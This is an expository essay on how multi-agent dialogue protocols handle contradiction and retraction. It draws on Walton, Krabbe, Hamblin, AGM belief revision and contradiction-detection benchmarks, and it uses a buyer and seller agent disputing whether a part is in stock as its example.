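# Contradiction and Change of Mind in Dialogue Between Agents: When to Break Off and When to Allow Revision

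## What agents are held to when they speak

Software agents are programs that act for a person or an organisation. To do their work, many of them have to ask other agents for information, argue with them about what is true, and bargain with them. A protocol governs such a dialogue by fixing which moves an agent may make at each point and what each move does. The protocol's designer must decide what happens when an agent retracts or contradicts something it said earlier. Argumentation theorists, who study how people reason with one another in conversation, have worked on that question since at least 1970, and designers of multi-agent systems adopted much of their framework.

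A buyer's agent asks a seller's agent whether a certain part is in stock, and the seller's agent says it is. They move on to price and delivery, but a few messages later the seller's agent says the part is not in stock. The buyer's agent must now leave, ask why the answer changed, or accept the correction and carry on. It can't tell from the two messages whether another customer took the last part in the meantime, the seller's agent misread its database, or the seller's agent knew all along that the part was out of stock and wanted to keep a customer talking.

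### Five kinds of dialogue

How much the first answer matters depends on what kind of dialogue the two agents are having. In 1995 Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe classified dialogues by their starting situation, the participants' aims, and the aim of the dialogue as a whole. *Types of Dialogue, Dialectical Relevance and Textual Congruity* (Walton and Macagno, 2007) reproduces the scheme. Five of its six types matter here. The sixth, eristic dialogue, is a quarrel and has few rules.

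| Type | Starting point | Aim | In the parts trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information-seeking | One party lacks knowledge that the other has | Pass the knowledge on | Is the part in stock? |
| Inquiry | Neither party knows | Prove or disprove a proposition together | Did a bad batch of steel cause last month's failures? |
| Persuasion | The parties' views conflict | Resolve the conflict by argument | The seller claims that the part fits the buyer's machine, and the buyer doubts it |
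| Negotiation | Interests conflict, but each party needs the other | Make a deal | Price and delivery date |
| Deliberation | Somebody has to act | Decide what to do | How to keep the buyer's machine running until the part arrives |

An agent that seeks information relies on the answerer because it has little knowledge of its own to check the answer against. Walton, in *How the Context of Dialogue of an Argument Influences Its Evaluation*, describes a variant of information-seeking dialogue called examination dialogue, in which the questioner also tests the answerer's reliability, for example by comparing its current statement with its previous ones. The buyer's agent can therefore use the second message to judge both the state of the shelf and how far to trust the seller's next answer.

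Inquiry is the strictest of the five. In its ideal form it is cumulative, meaning that a statement the parties have accepted stands until the inquiry closes, so nobody has to reopen the matter. In his commentary on a study of dialogue types by Cionea, Hample and Fink, Walton (2013) concedes that no scientific inquiry can rule out retraction, because scientific hypotheses are falsifiable. A high standard of proof only makes the need for retraction rare. Elizabeth Black and Anthony Hunter built an inquiry system for medical use on the assumption that an agent's beliefs stay fixed throughout the dialogue. That assumption fails in a warehouse, where the facts change between messages.

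In persuasion, a party wins by deriving its thesis from premises that the other party has accepted, so if the other party withdraws one premise, the whole argument can fail. Walton still permits withdrawal by default, and he requires a party to retract a statement it has accepted as soon as the other side proves it false. Krabbe (1999), in *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion*, adds that a dispute ends only when one side gives up its thesis or the other gives up its doubt, and he works out different rules for different kinds of statement.

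Walton and Macagno describe a commitment in negotiation as a concession of goods or services, offered to draw a comparable concession from the other side. Such a commitment is usually not a claim about what is true. Going back on it does harm because the other side has already given something in return or made plans. In an example from *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), on negotiation between language-model agents, one agent announces that it will take four units of silicon and no fiber, its partner plans around that, and the first agent then submits a claim for four silicon and six fiber.

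Deliberation binds agents less strictly to what they say. The parties choose with missing and even inconsistent information, as Walton puts it, and their proposals take shape only as they talk. When one agent asks another to justify a proposal, the second can either argue for it or drop it.

The stock question belongs to an information-seeking dialogue within a negotiation. Walton and Macagno describe a similar case in which a homeowner and a contractor negotiating a building contract disagree about the depth of the foundations. The contractor offers two feet in exchange for an earlier concession about the roof. The sensible owner refuses to trade and suggests that they look up the safety standards before bargaining further. Whether a part is in stock is also a fact that the bargain depends on. If the seller's agent had gone back on a price instead, the buyer's agent could have treated the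 reversal as a bargaining move and answered with one of its own. The buyer's agent has to know which dialogue a statement belongs to before it can judge the reversal.

Identifying a dialogue's type is harder than the table makes it look. Walton calls the types normative models, meaning that they are standards for judging conversations and that real conversations need not match them. When Cionea, Hample and Fink asked people how they would respond to transgressions in romantic relationships, none of the subjects used inquiry or deliberation. Walton was surprised, and suspected that the choice of scenarios explained the missing deliberation. The designer of a formal protocol can avoid the problem by writing the type into the rules. Agents that converse in free text have no such label, and their dialogues probably blur the types much as human ones do.

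### Belief and commitment

In *The mechanics of some formal inter-agent dialogues*, Parsons, McBurney and Wooldridge give each agent two sets of formulas, a belief set (Σ) that only the agent itself can read and a commitment store (CS) that both agents can read. The store holds the agent's commitments, which are the statements it is publicly held to, whether or not it believes them. The idea of such a store comes from the philosopher Charles Hamblin.

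Moves in the dialogue change the stores by fixed rules. If the seller's agent *S* asserts a proposition *p* at step *i*, then

CSᵢ(*S*) = CSᵢ₋₁(*S*) ∪ {*p*},

and the buyer's store stays as it was. An assertion carries a duty: if the buyer's agent challenges *p*, the seller's agent has to produce the grounds for it. Accepting *p* adds *p* to the store of the agent that accepts. Questions, challenges and rejections leave both stores alone.

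There is also a condition on asserting. Sklar, Parsons and Davies, in *When is it okay to lie?*, state it for the same family of systems: the speaker needs an acceptable argument for *p*, roughly one that it has no reason to doubt, built from its own beliefs and the other agent's commitments. With *p* for "the part is in stock" and ¬*p* for its denial, the purchase runs like this:

| Event | Seller's belief | Seller's store | Buyer's store |
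|---|---|---|---|
| The buyer's agent asks about *p* | *p* | empty | empty |
| The seller's agent asserts *p* | *p* | *p* | empty |
| The buyer's agent accepts *p* | *p* | *p* | *p* |
| A new stock report reaches the seller's agent | ¬*p* | *p* | *p* |
| The seller's agent asserts ¬*p* | ¬*p* | *p*, ¬*p* | *p* |

In the fourth row, the seller's agent has revised its beliefs, but its public commitments have not changed. In the last row, it adds a commitment that reflects its new belief. Its store now contains a contradiction, meaning two commitments of one party that cannot both hold, neither of which it has withdrawn. Parsons and colleagues point out that their set of moves has no retraction, so *p* can never leave the store. In *Risk Agoras* (2013), a protocol for scientific debate, a retraction deletes the item from the speaker's store. Under that rule, the seller's agent could withdraw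 *p*, assert ¬*p*, and have a consistent record. The buyer's agent, which accepted *p* on the seller's word, would still have *p* in its own store until it also retracted it.

An agent's commitments can differ from its beliefs. Suppose the buyer's agent challenges *p* while the seller's agent cannot reach its warehouse records. The seller's agent may retract *p* because it cannot prove it, yet still believe it. It may also lie, which Sklar and colleagues model with a third set, *J*, of invented justifications. An agent whose beliefs support ¬*p* may still assert *p* if the justifications in *J* would support it, and *p* enters the commitment store just as an honest assertion would.

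*Honest but Wrong* (2026) distinguishes honesty from truth over time. In its model, an agent's beliefs may change between a first step and a second, but whatever it said at the first step remains said. The model measures the honesty of each utterance against the beliefs the agent held when it spoke, and its truth against the actual state of the world. If the seller's records showed a part in stock, its first message was honest even if the shelf was already empty, and the later correction does not make that message dishonest.

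Some systems allow no gap between commitment and belief. *An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations* (2025) defines an agent's commitment store as the publicly available part of its original knowledge base, so every commitment is a belief by definition. That may be reasonable for experts who cooperate on a shared recommendation, but a buyer has no grounds for assuming that a seller believes everything it commits to.

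### Why protocols record commitments

The argument for basing rules on CS and not on Σ is that nobody can check Σ. Singh's *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* makes this objection to languages that define a message by its sender's beliefs and intentions. In an open system, different people build the agents in different ways, and there is no uniform method for determining what those agents believe. The buyer's agent therefore cannot enforce a rule that the seller's agent assert only what it believes, but it can enforce a rule that the seller's agent defend or retract its assertions, because both agents have the same transcript. McBurney and Parsons's *Retraction and revocation in agent deliberation dialogs* gives every agent a private store, but acknowledges that it would in general be impossible to verify whether a real agent conforms to this model.

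*Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* requires a language-model agent's commitments to be public, even though researchers can sometimes read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. The paper uses this private text only as supporting evidence that an agent remembered or abandoned a commitment. Requiring commitments to be public seems right even where the private text is faithful, because a partner can only plan around what it has heard.

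These agents do make commitments harder to track, because they write sentences, whereas a formal protocol labels every move. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) uses a prompt to give each sentence exactly one label, such as claim, challenge, concession or retraction. The system then updates each party's commitments after every turn. A sentence counts as a retraction only if the speaker was already committed to the statement. The record can be no more accurate than the labels. If the seller's agent writes that it "may be running low", one reader will see a retraction, another a new claim, and a third nothing that bears on *p*. A wrong label can add a contradiction to the record that the seller's agent never made.

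### What the buyer's agent can do

Between taking the correction at face value and walking out, the buyer's agent has several options. They are, roughly in order of severity:

1. Accept ¬*p*, withdraw its own acceptance of *p*, and plan again.
2. Ask for an explanation. A challenge to ¬*p* obliges the seller's agent to give its grounds, such as the time of the last stock count.
3. Point out that *p* and ¬*p* are both on record and demand that the seller's agent drop one. Hamblin had a special move for this, "Resolve".
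4. Reject ¬*p* and hold the seller's agent to *p*. This makes sense for a price and very little for a shelf.
5. Open a different dialogue, either to get the fact from another source or to settle what rules should apply to corrections.
6. Carry on, but give less weight to what the seller's agent says from then on.
7. Leave.

McBurney and Parsons class leaving a dialogue as a control statement, along with entering it or asking the other party to repeat itself. An agent can also follow an abandonment rule, under which it leaves whenever the other party contradicts an earlier statement, so that leaving works as a penalty. Asking for an explanation takes time and relies on the seller's agent to answer truthfully. Leaving needs no cooperation, which is much of its appeal, but a buyer's agent that leaves at once never finds out why the answer changed.

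### The dilemma

McBurney and Parsons take from Krabbe the problem of how much retraction a protocol should allow, and they see trouble at both extremes. Unlimited retraction lets malevolent, whimsical or bug-ridden agents "wreak havoc on a dialog" or delay its conclusion. But if a protocol forbids all retraction, rational agents may see no value in talking, since nobody could ever admit to a change of belief or intention.

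A seller's agent that may retract anything can say a part is in stock whenever the buyer's agent is about to leave, and out of stock whenever the buyer's agent asks for a delivery date, until the other suppliers have sold out. If retraction is banned, a seller's agent that has said the part is in stock and then finds the shelf empty must either stand by a false answer or contradict itself. A buyer's agent that knows about the ban can learn from "in stock" only what the seller's agent believed when it first spoke, and can't safely use any later message to update that.

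This argument rests on design reasoning, with no experiment to support it, and its two halves make different assumptions. Unlimited retraction causes harm when some agents are hostile, careless or broken. McBurney and Parsons exclude most of these cases from their formal model, where participants assume that the others are not engaged in malice or whimsy. A ban on retraction causes harm even among honest agents, as soon as one of them makes a mistake or the world changes. Agents with good reason to trust each other could therefore probably tolerate unlimited retraction, but hardly any agents could work under a ban.

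McBurney and Parsons considered letting the agents negotiate the retraction rules in a dialogue about the dialogue. They judged this too hard for the software of the time, because an agent would need to understand why another agent might prefer one rule to another. Their solution is to write into each proposal for action which agents have the power to revoke it. This covers promises, requests and commands, but not statements of fact such as "the part is in stock".

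## Telling a contradiction from a change of mind

Suppose the seller's agent writes at 10:00 that the part is in stock and at 10:12 that it is not. The buyer's agent has to work out whether the two messages contradict each other, which depends on logic and wording. It also has to work out why the seller's agent sent both, which usually requires evidence from outside the transcript.

### What counts as a contradiction

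Whether two commitments φ and ψ of an agent *S* can both hold often depends on the background facts *B* that both parties accept. They contradict each other at step *i* if

φ, ψ ∈ CSᵢ(*S*) and {φ, ψ} ∪ *B* ⊢ ⊥,

where ⊥ stands for an impossibility. "The part is in stock" and "the earliest we can ship is Thursday" clash only if both parties take it that parts in stock ship the same day.

The definition of contradiction applies only to complete statements, which specify the part, the place and the time. "In stock at 10:00" and "not in stock at 10:12" can both be true. But few agents write that way, and a buyer who reads "in stock" will assume it holds until told otherwise. If the protocol's designer has the commitment store date every statement, the seller's agent can escape almost any charge of contradiction by pointing out that its first message was about 10:00. If the store instead treats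 undated statements as standing claims, the seller's agent contradicts itself whenever it reports a change without first retracting its earlier claim. Standing claims are probably the better default for trade, because the buyer makes plans based on them.

Some contradictions are a matter of emphasis. *RankJudge* (2026) generates synthetic dialogues for testing language models as judges. In one type of flaw it includes in these dialogues, an assistant contradicts itself by shifting a qualifier, so that a "primary factor" becomes "one of several factors". But one of several factors can also be the primary one, so the two statements meet the definition of a contradiction only if *B* includes the convention that speakers make the strongest claim they can support. People do rely on that convention, but a designer who adds it to *B* will find many more contradictions, and more of them will be disputable.

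### Five causes of the same two messages

| Cause | What happened | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| A lie | The seller's agent read at 9:55 that the shelf was empty | A log of that database query |
| New evidence | The shelf was empty at 10:00, but the database listed one part until a recount at 10:10 | The recount, and the old database entry |
| A change in the world | Another customer bought the last part at 10:07 | A sale dated between the two messages |
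| An ambiguous word | "In stock" first meant the central warehouse, then the local depot | Both statements prove true once the seller's agent names the place |
| A slip or lost context | The shelf and the database stayed the same, and the agent misread or forgot an entry | A different answer when someone asks again with the entry in view |

Knowing what was on the shelf and what the database listed at 10:00 is enough to distinguish most of the explanations. If the part was on the shelf and left it before 10:12, the first message was true. If the shelf was empty but the database listed a part, the first message was false but honest. If the shelf was empty and the database listed nothing, the seller's agent either lied or slipped, and the buyer's agent needs a longer history to tell which, because the records look the same in both cases. Lies should mostly favour the seller, while slips should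 also sometimes lead the seller's agent to turn customers away from parts it has.

Slips of this kind are well documented in language-model agents, which often keep a written summary of the situation and rewrite it as they go. *KEEPER* (2026) traces one such summary while the agent stands in a kitchen with an empty metal pot. The summary wrongly records that the agent is in the bathroom and that the pot contains an unknown substance. One update corrects the room but not the pot's contents, although the same observation contradicts both errors. Later the recorded room is wrong again. Anyone who asked this agent where it was at different times could have received contradictory answers, although the agent wasn't lying and nothing in its environment had changed.

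*BeliefShift* (2026) similarly distinguishes revision caused by outside evidence from drift without new information. This suggests that the buyer's agent should ask what new information arrived between 10:00 and 10:12. If the seller's agent can name the recount or the sale, somebody could check its answer.

But the seller holds nearly all of this evidence. A lying agent will probably claim that another customer bought the last part, because that excuse is easy to make up and implies no fault in its first message. To check that claim, the buyer's agent would need a record that the seller doesn't control, such as a courier's collection time, or a log that the seller could not have altered afterwards.

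An agent should also treat the first statement differently depending on the cause of the conflict. *MemConflict* (Tao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sorts conflicts in an assistant's long-term memory into three types. In a dynamic conflict, a later true statement replaces an earlier one. In a static conflict, a later false statement contradicts a stable fact and should not overwrite it. In a conditional conflict, both statements are valid under different conditions. A buyer's agent that always believes the latest message handles only dynamic conflicts correctly. Tao and colleagues tested six memory systems on simulated conversations and found that the systems' strengths varied by type of conflict.

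### Correcting a picture and following a change

Logicians have separate theories for new evidence and for a changed world. The standard theory for new evidence, called belief revision, is AGM, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. In AGM, the world stays fixed, and the agent's beliefs about it may be mistaken. When new information φ arrives, the agent must end up believing φ, must stay consistent if φ is consistent, and should give up as little as possible.

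Take a seller's agent that believes the part is in stock (*p*), that parts in stock ship today (*p* → *s*), and that the part costs 40 euros (*c*). A recount establishes ¬*p*. If the agent simply added ¬*p* to its beliefs *K*, it would believe a contradiction. It therefore first removes enough of *K* that *p* no longer follows, and then adds ¬*p*:

*K* \* ¬*p* = (*K* ÷ *p*) + ¬*p*.

The price *c* has nothing to do with the recount, so the agent should keep it. It is less clear whether the agent will keep *s*, the belief that the part ships today. The agent believed *s* only because of *p*, but AGM does not record which beliefs came from which, so its basic rules allow an agent to keep *s*. Jon Doyle's truth maintenance system of 1979 did record the reasons for each belief, and would drop *s* once *p* was removed.

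In 1991 Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon showed that keeping beliefs current when the world changes takes a different operation from revision, called belief update. In a version of their example, an agent knows that a crate holds either a pump or a valve, but not both. It then learns that the crate contains a pump. If somebody looked inside and found the pump, the agent should revise its beliefs and conclude that there is no valve. If somebody has just put a pump in, the agent should update its beliefs, and it does not know whether the crate also holds a valve.

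Revision compares the new information with the agent's picture as a whole. Update takes each situation *w* that the agent considered possible, asks how that situation would have changed, and collects the results:

*K* ⋄ φ = the union, over every *w* in *K*, of the φ-situations closest to *w*.

"Pump only" stays "pump only", while "valve only" becomes "pump and valve", so both remain possible.

According to the survey *From Doyle to AGM* (2026), Doyle's early work treated the two kinds of change together. Later theorists separated them, and planning systems now typically use one formalism for the effects of actions and another, AGM-style revision, for what an agent senses or hears.

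When the seller's agent revises from *p* to ¬*p*, it implies that its 10:00 message was wrong. The buyer's agent should then reconsider whatever it inferred from that message, and perhaps trust the seller's database less. When the seller's agent updates, the 10:00 message remains true of 10:00, and the buyer's agent only has to change its plans. The buyer's agent can't tell from the words "not in stock" whether the message is a revision or an update. A protocol could require the speaker to state the time from which the new statement holds. "Not in stock since 10:07" is an update, and "not in stock, and it wasn't at 10:00 either" is a revision. An agent could still lie about the time, but its more specific claim would be easier to check.

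### Beliefs that wait for the dialogue to end

Formal dialogue systems have often avoided the problem by keeping beliefs fixed during the dialogue. In *How agents alter their beliefs after an argumentation-based dialogue* (2005), Parsons and Sklar let only the commitment stores grow while the agents talked. Each agent could change its belief set Σ afterwards. Suppose one agent believes *p* and *p* → *q*, and the other believes only *p*. The first asserts *q*, the second challenges it, and the first gives *p* and *p* → *q* as grounds. The second accepts them, and after the dialogue it adds *p* → *q* and *q* to its beliefs.

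Parsons and Sklar compared four ways of making that change. An agent could add everything the other had asserted, add only the grounds for newly acceptable conclusions, add every newly acceptable proposition, or replace each belief whose negation had become acceptable. They preferred the third because it adds exactly the propositions that became acceptable through the dialogue. This option removes no beliefs, and they left removal for future work.

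They also proved that two agents that keep talking about new subjects will come to hold the same beliefs, provided that they never deadlock and that each must challenge or counter an assertion before rejecting it. The result concerns only agreement, because the model includes no world that could make a belief true or false, or that could change between two messages.

With beliefs fixed, a reversal looks like proof of deceit. Parsons and Sklar define an agent as "caught in a lie" over *p* if it is forced to assert both *p* and ¬*p* in the same dialogue. They restrict the definition to a single dialogue because an agent might innocently have changed its mind between two. If a lying agent has to assert *p* with probability *P*(*p*) and ¬*p* with probability *P*(¬*p*), independently, then over *n* dialogues

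Pr(caught) = 1 − (1 − *P*(*p*)·*P*(¬*p*))ⁿ,

which approaches 1 as *n* grows. With both probabilities at 0.1, the chance of being caught is 1 percent in one dialogue and about 63 percent over a hundred.

The assumption leaves out every innocent cause in the table above. A seller's agent whose last part is sold at 10:07 counts as a liar at 10:12 if the dialogue is still open. If the agents had closed their dialogue about stock at 10:05 and opened a new one about price, the same two messages would be innocent. Software design often determines where one dialogue ends and the next begins, so that boundary seems a poor basis for an accusation.

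Even in the model, an honest agent can contradict itself. Its grounds for an assertion may include the other agent's commitments, which grow during the dialogue. After the seller's agent has asserted *p*, a strong argument from the buyer's agent could leave it with better support for ¬*p* than for *p*. If it then asserted ¬*p* to defend another claim, it would have asserted both without lying. By the same formula, an honest agent with a fixed chance of reversing itself in each dialogue will almost certainly do so at least once over enough dialogues.

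### The preface paradox

So far every clash has involved a fault, a misunderstanding or a change. In 1965 Makinson, one of the three AGM theorists, described a case that seems to involve none of these. An author asserts every sentence in a book but writes in the preface that the book surely contains mistakes. The sentences and the preface cannot all be true.

The author still seems reasonable. She checked each sentence and has good grounds for it, but she also knows that her earlier books contained errors, as nearly all long books do. If the book makes 300 independent claims and each has a 99 percent chance of being true, the chance that all are true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. If she left out the preface, or withdrew a sentence at random to restore consistency, she would give her readers worse information.

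One reply keeps all the author's beliefs but gives up the rule that a person who accepts each of many statements must also accept their conjunction. Henry Kyburg, who had met the same problem with lottery tickets, rejected this rule. Other replies weaken what the author asserts. Hannes Leitgeb has proposed that publishing the book commits her only to the great majority of its sentences being true. That restores consistency, but it fits badly with assertion as a dialogue protocol defines it. If a reader challenges sentence 47, the author owes grounds for that sentence and can't answer that she only said most of them were true.

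Mark Kaplan has argued that a person's views should be consistent. When critics derive a contradiction from someone's views, they expect that person to give up at least one of them. If inconsistent views can be reasonable, it is unclear why the person should do so.

Simple arithmetic resolves much of this worry. If *n* statements cannot all be true, at least one is false, so their probabilities of being false add up to at least 1, and their average probability of being true is at most 1 − 1/*n*. For two contradictory statements, that limit is 50 percent, so nobody can have good grounds for both. For the 300 sentences and the preface, it is 99.7 percent, so someone can have excellent grounds for every one. The critic's demand is therefore strong when the contradiction involves two or three statements and weakens as the number grows.

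If two statements contradict each other only when they cannot both be true, an author who says in her preface that some sentence in her book is false has not contradicted herself. "Sentence 47 is true" and "some sentence in this book is false" can both hold, and so can any other pair she has asserted. A protocol that joined all her commitments into one long statement would find a contradiction and could penalise her for the preface. It would treat a seller's agent the same way if the agent published 10,000 stock levels with a note that some are out of date, even though the note makes the list more useful.

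Checking statements only in pairs misses some real faults. A seller's agent might write that the part is in the north or the south warehouse, then that it isn't in the north one, and later that it isn't in the south one. No two of these messages contradict each other, but at most two of the three can be true, so their average probability cannot exceed two thirds, and the buyer could fairly complain. A sensible checker would look for contradictions within small groups of related statements and ignore those that only appear across the whole record.

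### Detecting contradictions automatically

An agent that converses in free text needs software to find even the simple clashes. Nie, Williamson and colleagues (2020) built DECODE, an early dataset for this purpose, in *I like fish, especially dolphins*. They asked crowdworkers to add a line or two to existing dialogues so that the last speaker contradicted something he or she had said earlier. This produced 17,713 contradictory dialogues, of which three other workers verified 4,121.

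Their best detector was a sentence-pair classifier. It compares the last utterance *uₙ* with each earlier utterance by the same speaker, one pair at a time, and takes the highest score:

score = max *f*(*uᵢ*, *uₙ*), over all earlier *uᵢ* by that speaker.

The pair method reports a contradiction if the score exceeds a threshold, which Nie and colleagues set at 0.5. It was right on 93 percent of human-written test dialogues, half of which were contradictory, and on 85 percent of conversations between people and chatbots. A model that read the whole dialogue as one text was right on 97 percent of the first set but only 70 percent of the second. Nie and colleagues also deleted the earlier turns that the last line contradicted, so that no contradiction remained. The pair method was then right 78 percent of the time and the whole-dialogue model only 34 percent, apparently because the whole-dialogue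 model had learned what a contradictory last line tends to look like.

The pair method can't distinguish a change of mind from a contradiction. It takes the maximum score over all earlier utterances, so adding another utterance can raise the score but never lower it. If the seller's agent writes "I withdraw what I said about stock" before "the part is not in stock", the clash with its first message scores as high as it would without the withdrawal.

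Detectors also look more accurate on balanced tests than in actual conversations, where contradictions are rarer. Nie and colleagues ran their detector on every chatbot utterance in 764 conversations, and only 381 of the 8,933 utterances were contradictions. It found 74 percent of them, or about 280, but it also raised about 900 false alarms, so only 24 percent of its warnings were correct.

Language models detect contradictions better. In *VISTA*, Lewis, Perrault and colleagues (2025) tested several models on 500 dialogues, half of which included a speaker contradicting an earlier turn. The counts below follow from the rates they report for models that judged each dialogue directly.

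| Model | Contradictions found (of 250) | False alarms (of 250 clean dialogues) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 217 | 20 |
| GPT-4o | 159 | 18 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 130 | 20 |
| Qwen3-32B | 187 | 88 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 236 | 219 |

GPT-5 missed 13 percent of the contradictions and flagged 8 percent of the clean dialogues. The smallest model flagged nearly everything. Newer models probably make fewer errors, but how often their warnings are right still depends on how common contradictions are. If 4 percent of cases were real contradictions, roughly the share in the chatbot conversations, a detector with GPT-5's error rates would be right in about one warning out of three. At 1 percent it would be right in one out of ten, and in either case a buyer's agent that left at every warning would mostly be leaving honest sellers.

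Lewis and colleagues also tested a method of their own, which splits each turn into separate claims and checks them against a growing list of earlier ones. GPT-5 found only 15 percent of the contradictions this way when it couldn't see the dialogue. In one example, an assistant says its brother is outside the town in one claim and inside the city in another. Both claims could be true if it had two brothers, and only the dialogue makes clear that it has one. GPT-5 found 86 percent when it was also given the full dialogue. The list of earlier claims, which is close to a commitment store, then made little difference to GPT-5 but helped the weaker models considerably.

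Longer conversations are harder. *Beyond a Million Tokens* (Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues, 2025) introduces BEAM, a benchmark of 100 conversations of up to ten million tokens (word fragments). One of its ten tasks is to find and reconcile inconsistent statements in widely separated turns. Overall performance fell substantially as the conversations grew. Tao and colleagues also found that memory systems did worse when the two conflicting statements were further apart.

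A later remark can also undo an earlier one without denying it. If the seller's agent writes that it would have to order the part from Germany, it has in effect withdrawn "in stock". *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models notice such implicit conflicts in what users tell them and act accordingly. The best model was 55.2 percent accurate overall. The models often found the newer information but still accepted questions that assumed the old information.

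These error rates come from chatbots and assistants. A detector could well do worse when two agents negotiate, because the other agent may be trying to hide the contradiction.

### Recording what depends on what

Finding the clash is only part of the job, because other statements may rest on the one that falls. He, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Continuation*, built a verifier that keeps track of this, in the tradition of Doyle's truth maintenance. A language model, the Interpreter, reads each utterance and labels it with one or more of eight operations:

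- Observe, hypothesize and resolve introduce or settle claims.
- Support, undermine and revise strengthen, weaken or abandon them.
- Question opens an issue, and expand-awareness brings in an option nobody had considered.

Ordinary software then updates a map of every claim, the agent committed to it, the claims it depends on, and whether it still stands.

Suppose the map holds the claims "in stock", "ships today" and "arrives tomorrow", where each depends on the one before, and an independent claim, "costs 40 euros". If the seller's agent withdraws "in stock", the software follows the links and flags the two delivery claims but not the price. The verifier accepts a new statement as grounded only if every claim it depends on, directly or indirectly, still stands. This check needs no further call to a language model, and finding what a withdrawal affects takes less than a microsecond even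 after 2,000 turns.

He and colleagues wrote two dialogues to test the method. In the first, a 13-turn dialogue, three engineers trace a system failure, blame a database for the login errors, and then discover that the login errors are overloading the database. In the second, a 19-turn dialogue, a team chooses software for shared editing. The map has to trace the effects of a withdrawn claim through several links. In the first dialogue, looking only one link away found all the affected claims for one of four withdrawals, while following every link found them for all four. On 64 further scenarios drawn from 16 case files, looking one link away succeeded in 13 and following every link succeeded in all 64.

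Those perfect scores depend on a correct map. GPT-4o also answered all 64 correctly when given only the relevant chain of claims, and 61 when it had to read the full files. The software's main advantages here are speed and predictability.

The Interpreter is the weak point. Given full instructions and a summary of the map, Claude Sonnet 4 labelled 63 percent of the turns in the debugging dialogue exactly right. The turns that matter most for telling a contradiction from a revision are the four where a claim's standing changed. On those, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 30 percent and GPT-4o 50 percent. Four turns are far too few for a reliable rate, but these results give no reason to trust the labels in a dispute.

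Results on larger benchmarks are more encouraging. ReviseQA contains 930 scenarios in which the premises of a conclusion change seven times. GPT-4o answered correctly after all seven changes in 16 percent of scenarios when it worked from the raw text, 24 percent when it retrieved relevant passages first, and 35 percent with the verifier. The verifier received the changes in structured form, but letting GPT-4o extract them from the text altered the results by at most about two percentage points. On BEAM, where the Interpreter always worked from raw text, the verifier scored 0.249 against 0.202 for retrieval on questions whose evidence included a revised premise, but it did not help when no premise had been revised.

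Changes in ReviseQA are explicit, but sellers often change a claim without saying so. The verifier marks a claim as abandoned only when the speaker explicitly retracts or contradicts it. If an agent restates the same attribute with a new value, the verifier records another observation and leaves the old claim's status unchanged. So if a seller says "we have three left" and later "we have none left", the claim "ships today" could still look well supported. The verifier also treats every observation as sincere, so its map would be the same whether the seller's agent lied at 10:00 or lost its last part at 10:07.

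## Rules for taking a statement back

A seller's agent that has said "in stock" and then finds the shelf empty needs a move to take the statement back. Hamblin, who introduced commitment stores, provided one in 1970. In his "Why-Because system with questions", a party removes *S* from its store by saying "No commitment *S*", and it can list several statements in one move. If *S* was not in the store, the move only means that the speaker takes no position on *S*.

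Hamblin also gave each party a way to force a retraction. When one party's store contains both *S* and its negation ¬*S*, the other can say "Resolve *S*". The first party must then reply "No commitment *S*" or "No commitment ¬*S*". Krabbe illustrates the problem with a man who says that he never answers questions. Asked whether that is his answer to the question, he says it is. When the questioner points out that he has now answered one, he changes "never" to "sometimes".

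The party that contradicted itself chooses which statement to drop. A seller's agent that has said both "in stock" and "not in stock" can therefore keep the false statement, then withdraw that one too a few messages later. Krabbe notes that in Hamblin's system both parties can keep retracting forever. The buyer's agent is then left with a plan based on a statement that no longer stands. Better records would not solve this problem, because nobody disputes what the seller's agent said.

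### Retracting before denying

A common requirement is that a party may not assert *p* and later ¬*p* in the same dialogue unless it has retracted *p* in between. McBurney, Parsons and Johnson, in *When are two protocols the same?*, give this as an example of a combination rule, which is a rule that allows, forbids or requires a move depending on what has gone before. In the notation used earlier, *S* may assert ¬*p* at step *i* only if

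*p* ∉ CSᵢ₋₁(*S*).

The seller's agent must then send "I withdraw what I said about stock" before it sends "not in stock". This adds one message, but it gives the buyer's agent explicit notice that a statement it relied on no longer stands. Software can enforce the rule by rejecting "not in stock" until the withdrawal arrives. But the rule doesn't limit how often a party reverses itself. A seller's agent can say "in stock", withdraw it, say "not in stock", withdraw that, and say "in stock" again.

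The rule is also limited to plain negations. Suppose the seller's agent asserts that parts in stock ship the same day, that the part is in stock, and that the part won't ship today. No two of these statements are negations of each other, so the rule allows all three. *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue* (Prakken, 2006) reviews two kinds of rule that also cover inconsistencies like this one. In an earlier protocol of Prakken's, every move must leave the speaker's commitments consistent, so the seller's agent could not send the last message. In a protocol that Mackenzie published in 1979, the seller's agent may send it, but the buyer's agent can demand that the seller's agent repair the inconsistency. Mackenzie limits such demands to immediate consequences of a party's commitments. A party committed to *p*, *p* → *q* and *q* → *r* can be held to *q* but not yet to *r*.

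Checking every move for consistency gives the earliest warning, but it would also stop a seller's agent that has listed 10,000 stock levels from adding that some of them are out of date. Repair on demand is probably the better rule for large commitment stores because the buyer's agent can ignore inconsistencies that don't affect its purchase, although it has to notice the ones that do.

### Krabbe's five kinds of commitment

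None of these rules makes it harder to withdraw an important statement than a trivial one. Krabbe's proposal, which builds on his 1995 book with Douglas Walton, makes how hard it is to retract a statement depend on the kind of commitment. He distinguishes assertions, which the speaker must defend, from mere concessions, which the speaker need not defend. If Olga concedes to Peter that the almanac is right, he is not entitled to ask why she thinks so, because she only agreed to let him use the statement.

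He then divides concessions by how hard they are to take back. The table below shows different ways a party can become committed to the same statement, that the manufacturer's catalogue is accurate.

| Kind of commitment | How the party came to hold it | Can the party withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|
| Assertion | The seller's agent claims it as a reason for its own view | Yes, without giving reasons, but other reasons may fall with it |
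| Free concession | The buyer's agent grants it when asked | Yes, without giving reasons, if the dialogue is a lenient one |
| Presumption | Buyers and sellers in this trade normally take it for granted | Only with reasons |
| Principle | The buyer's agent has long relied on it, and admits this when the seller's agent points it out | Not during this dialogue |
| Axiom | Both parties agreed that it would hold throughout the dialogue | No, and denying it ends the dialogue |

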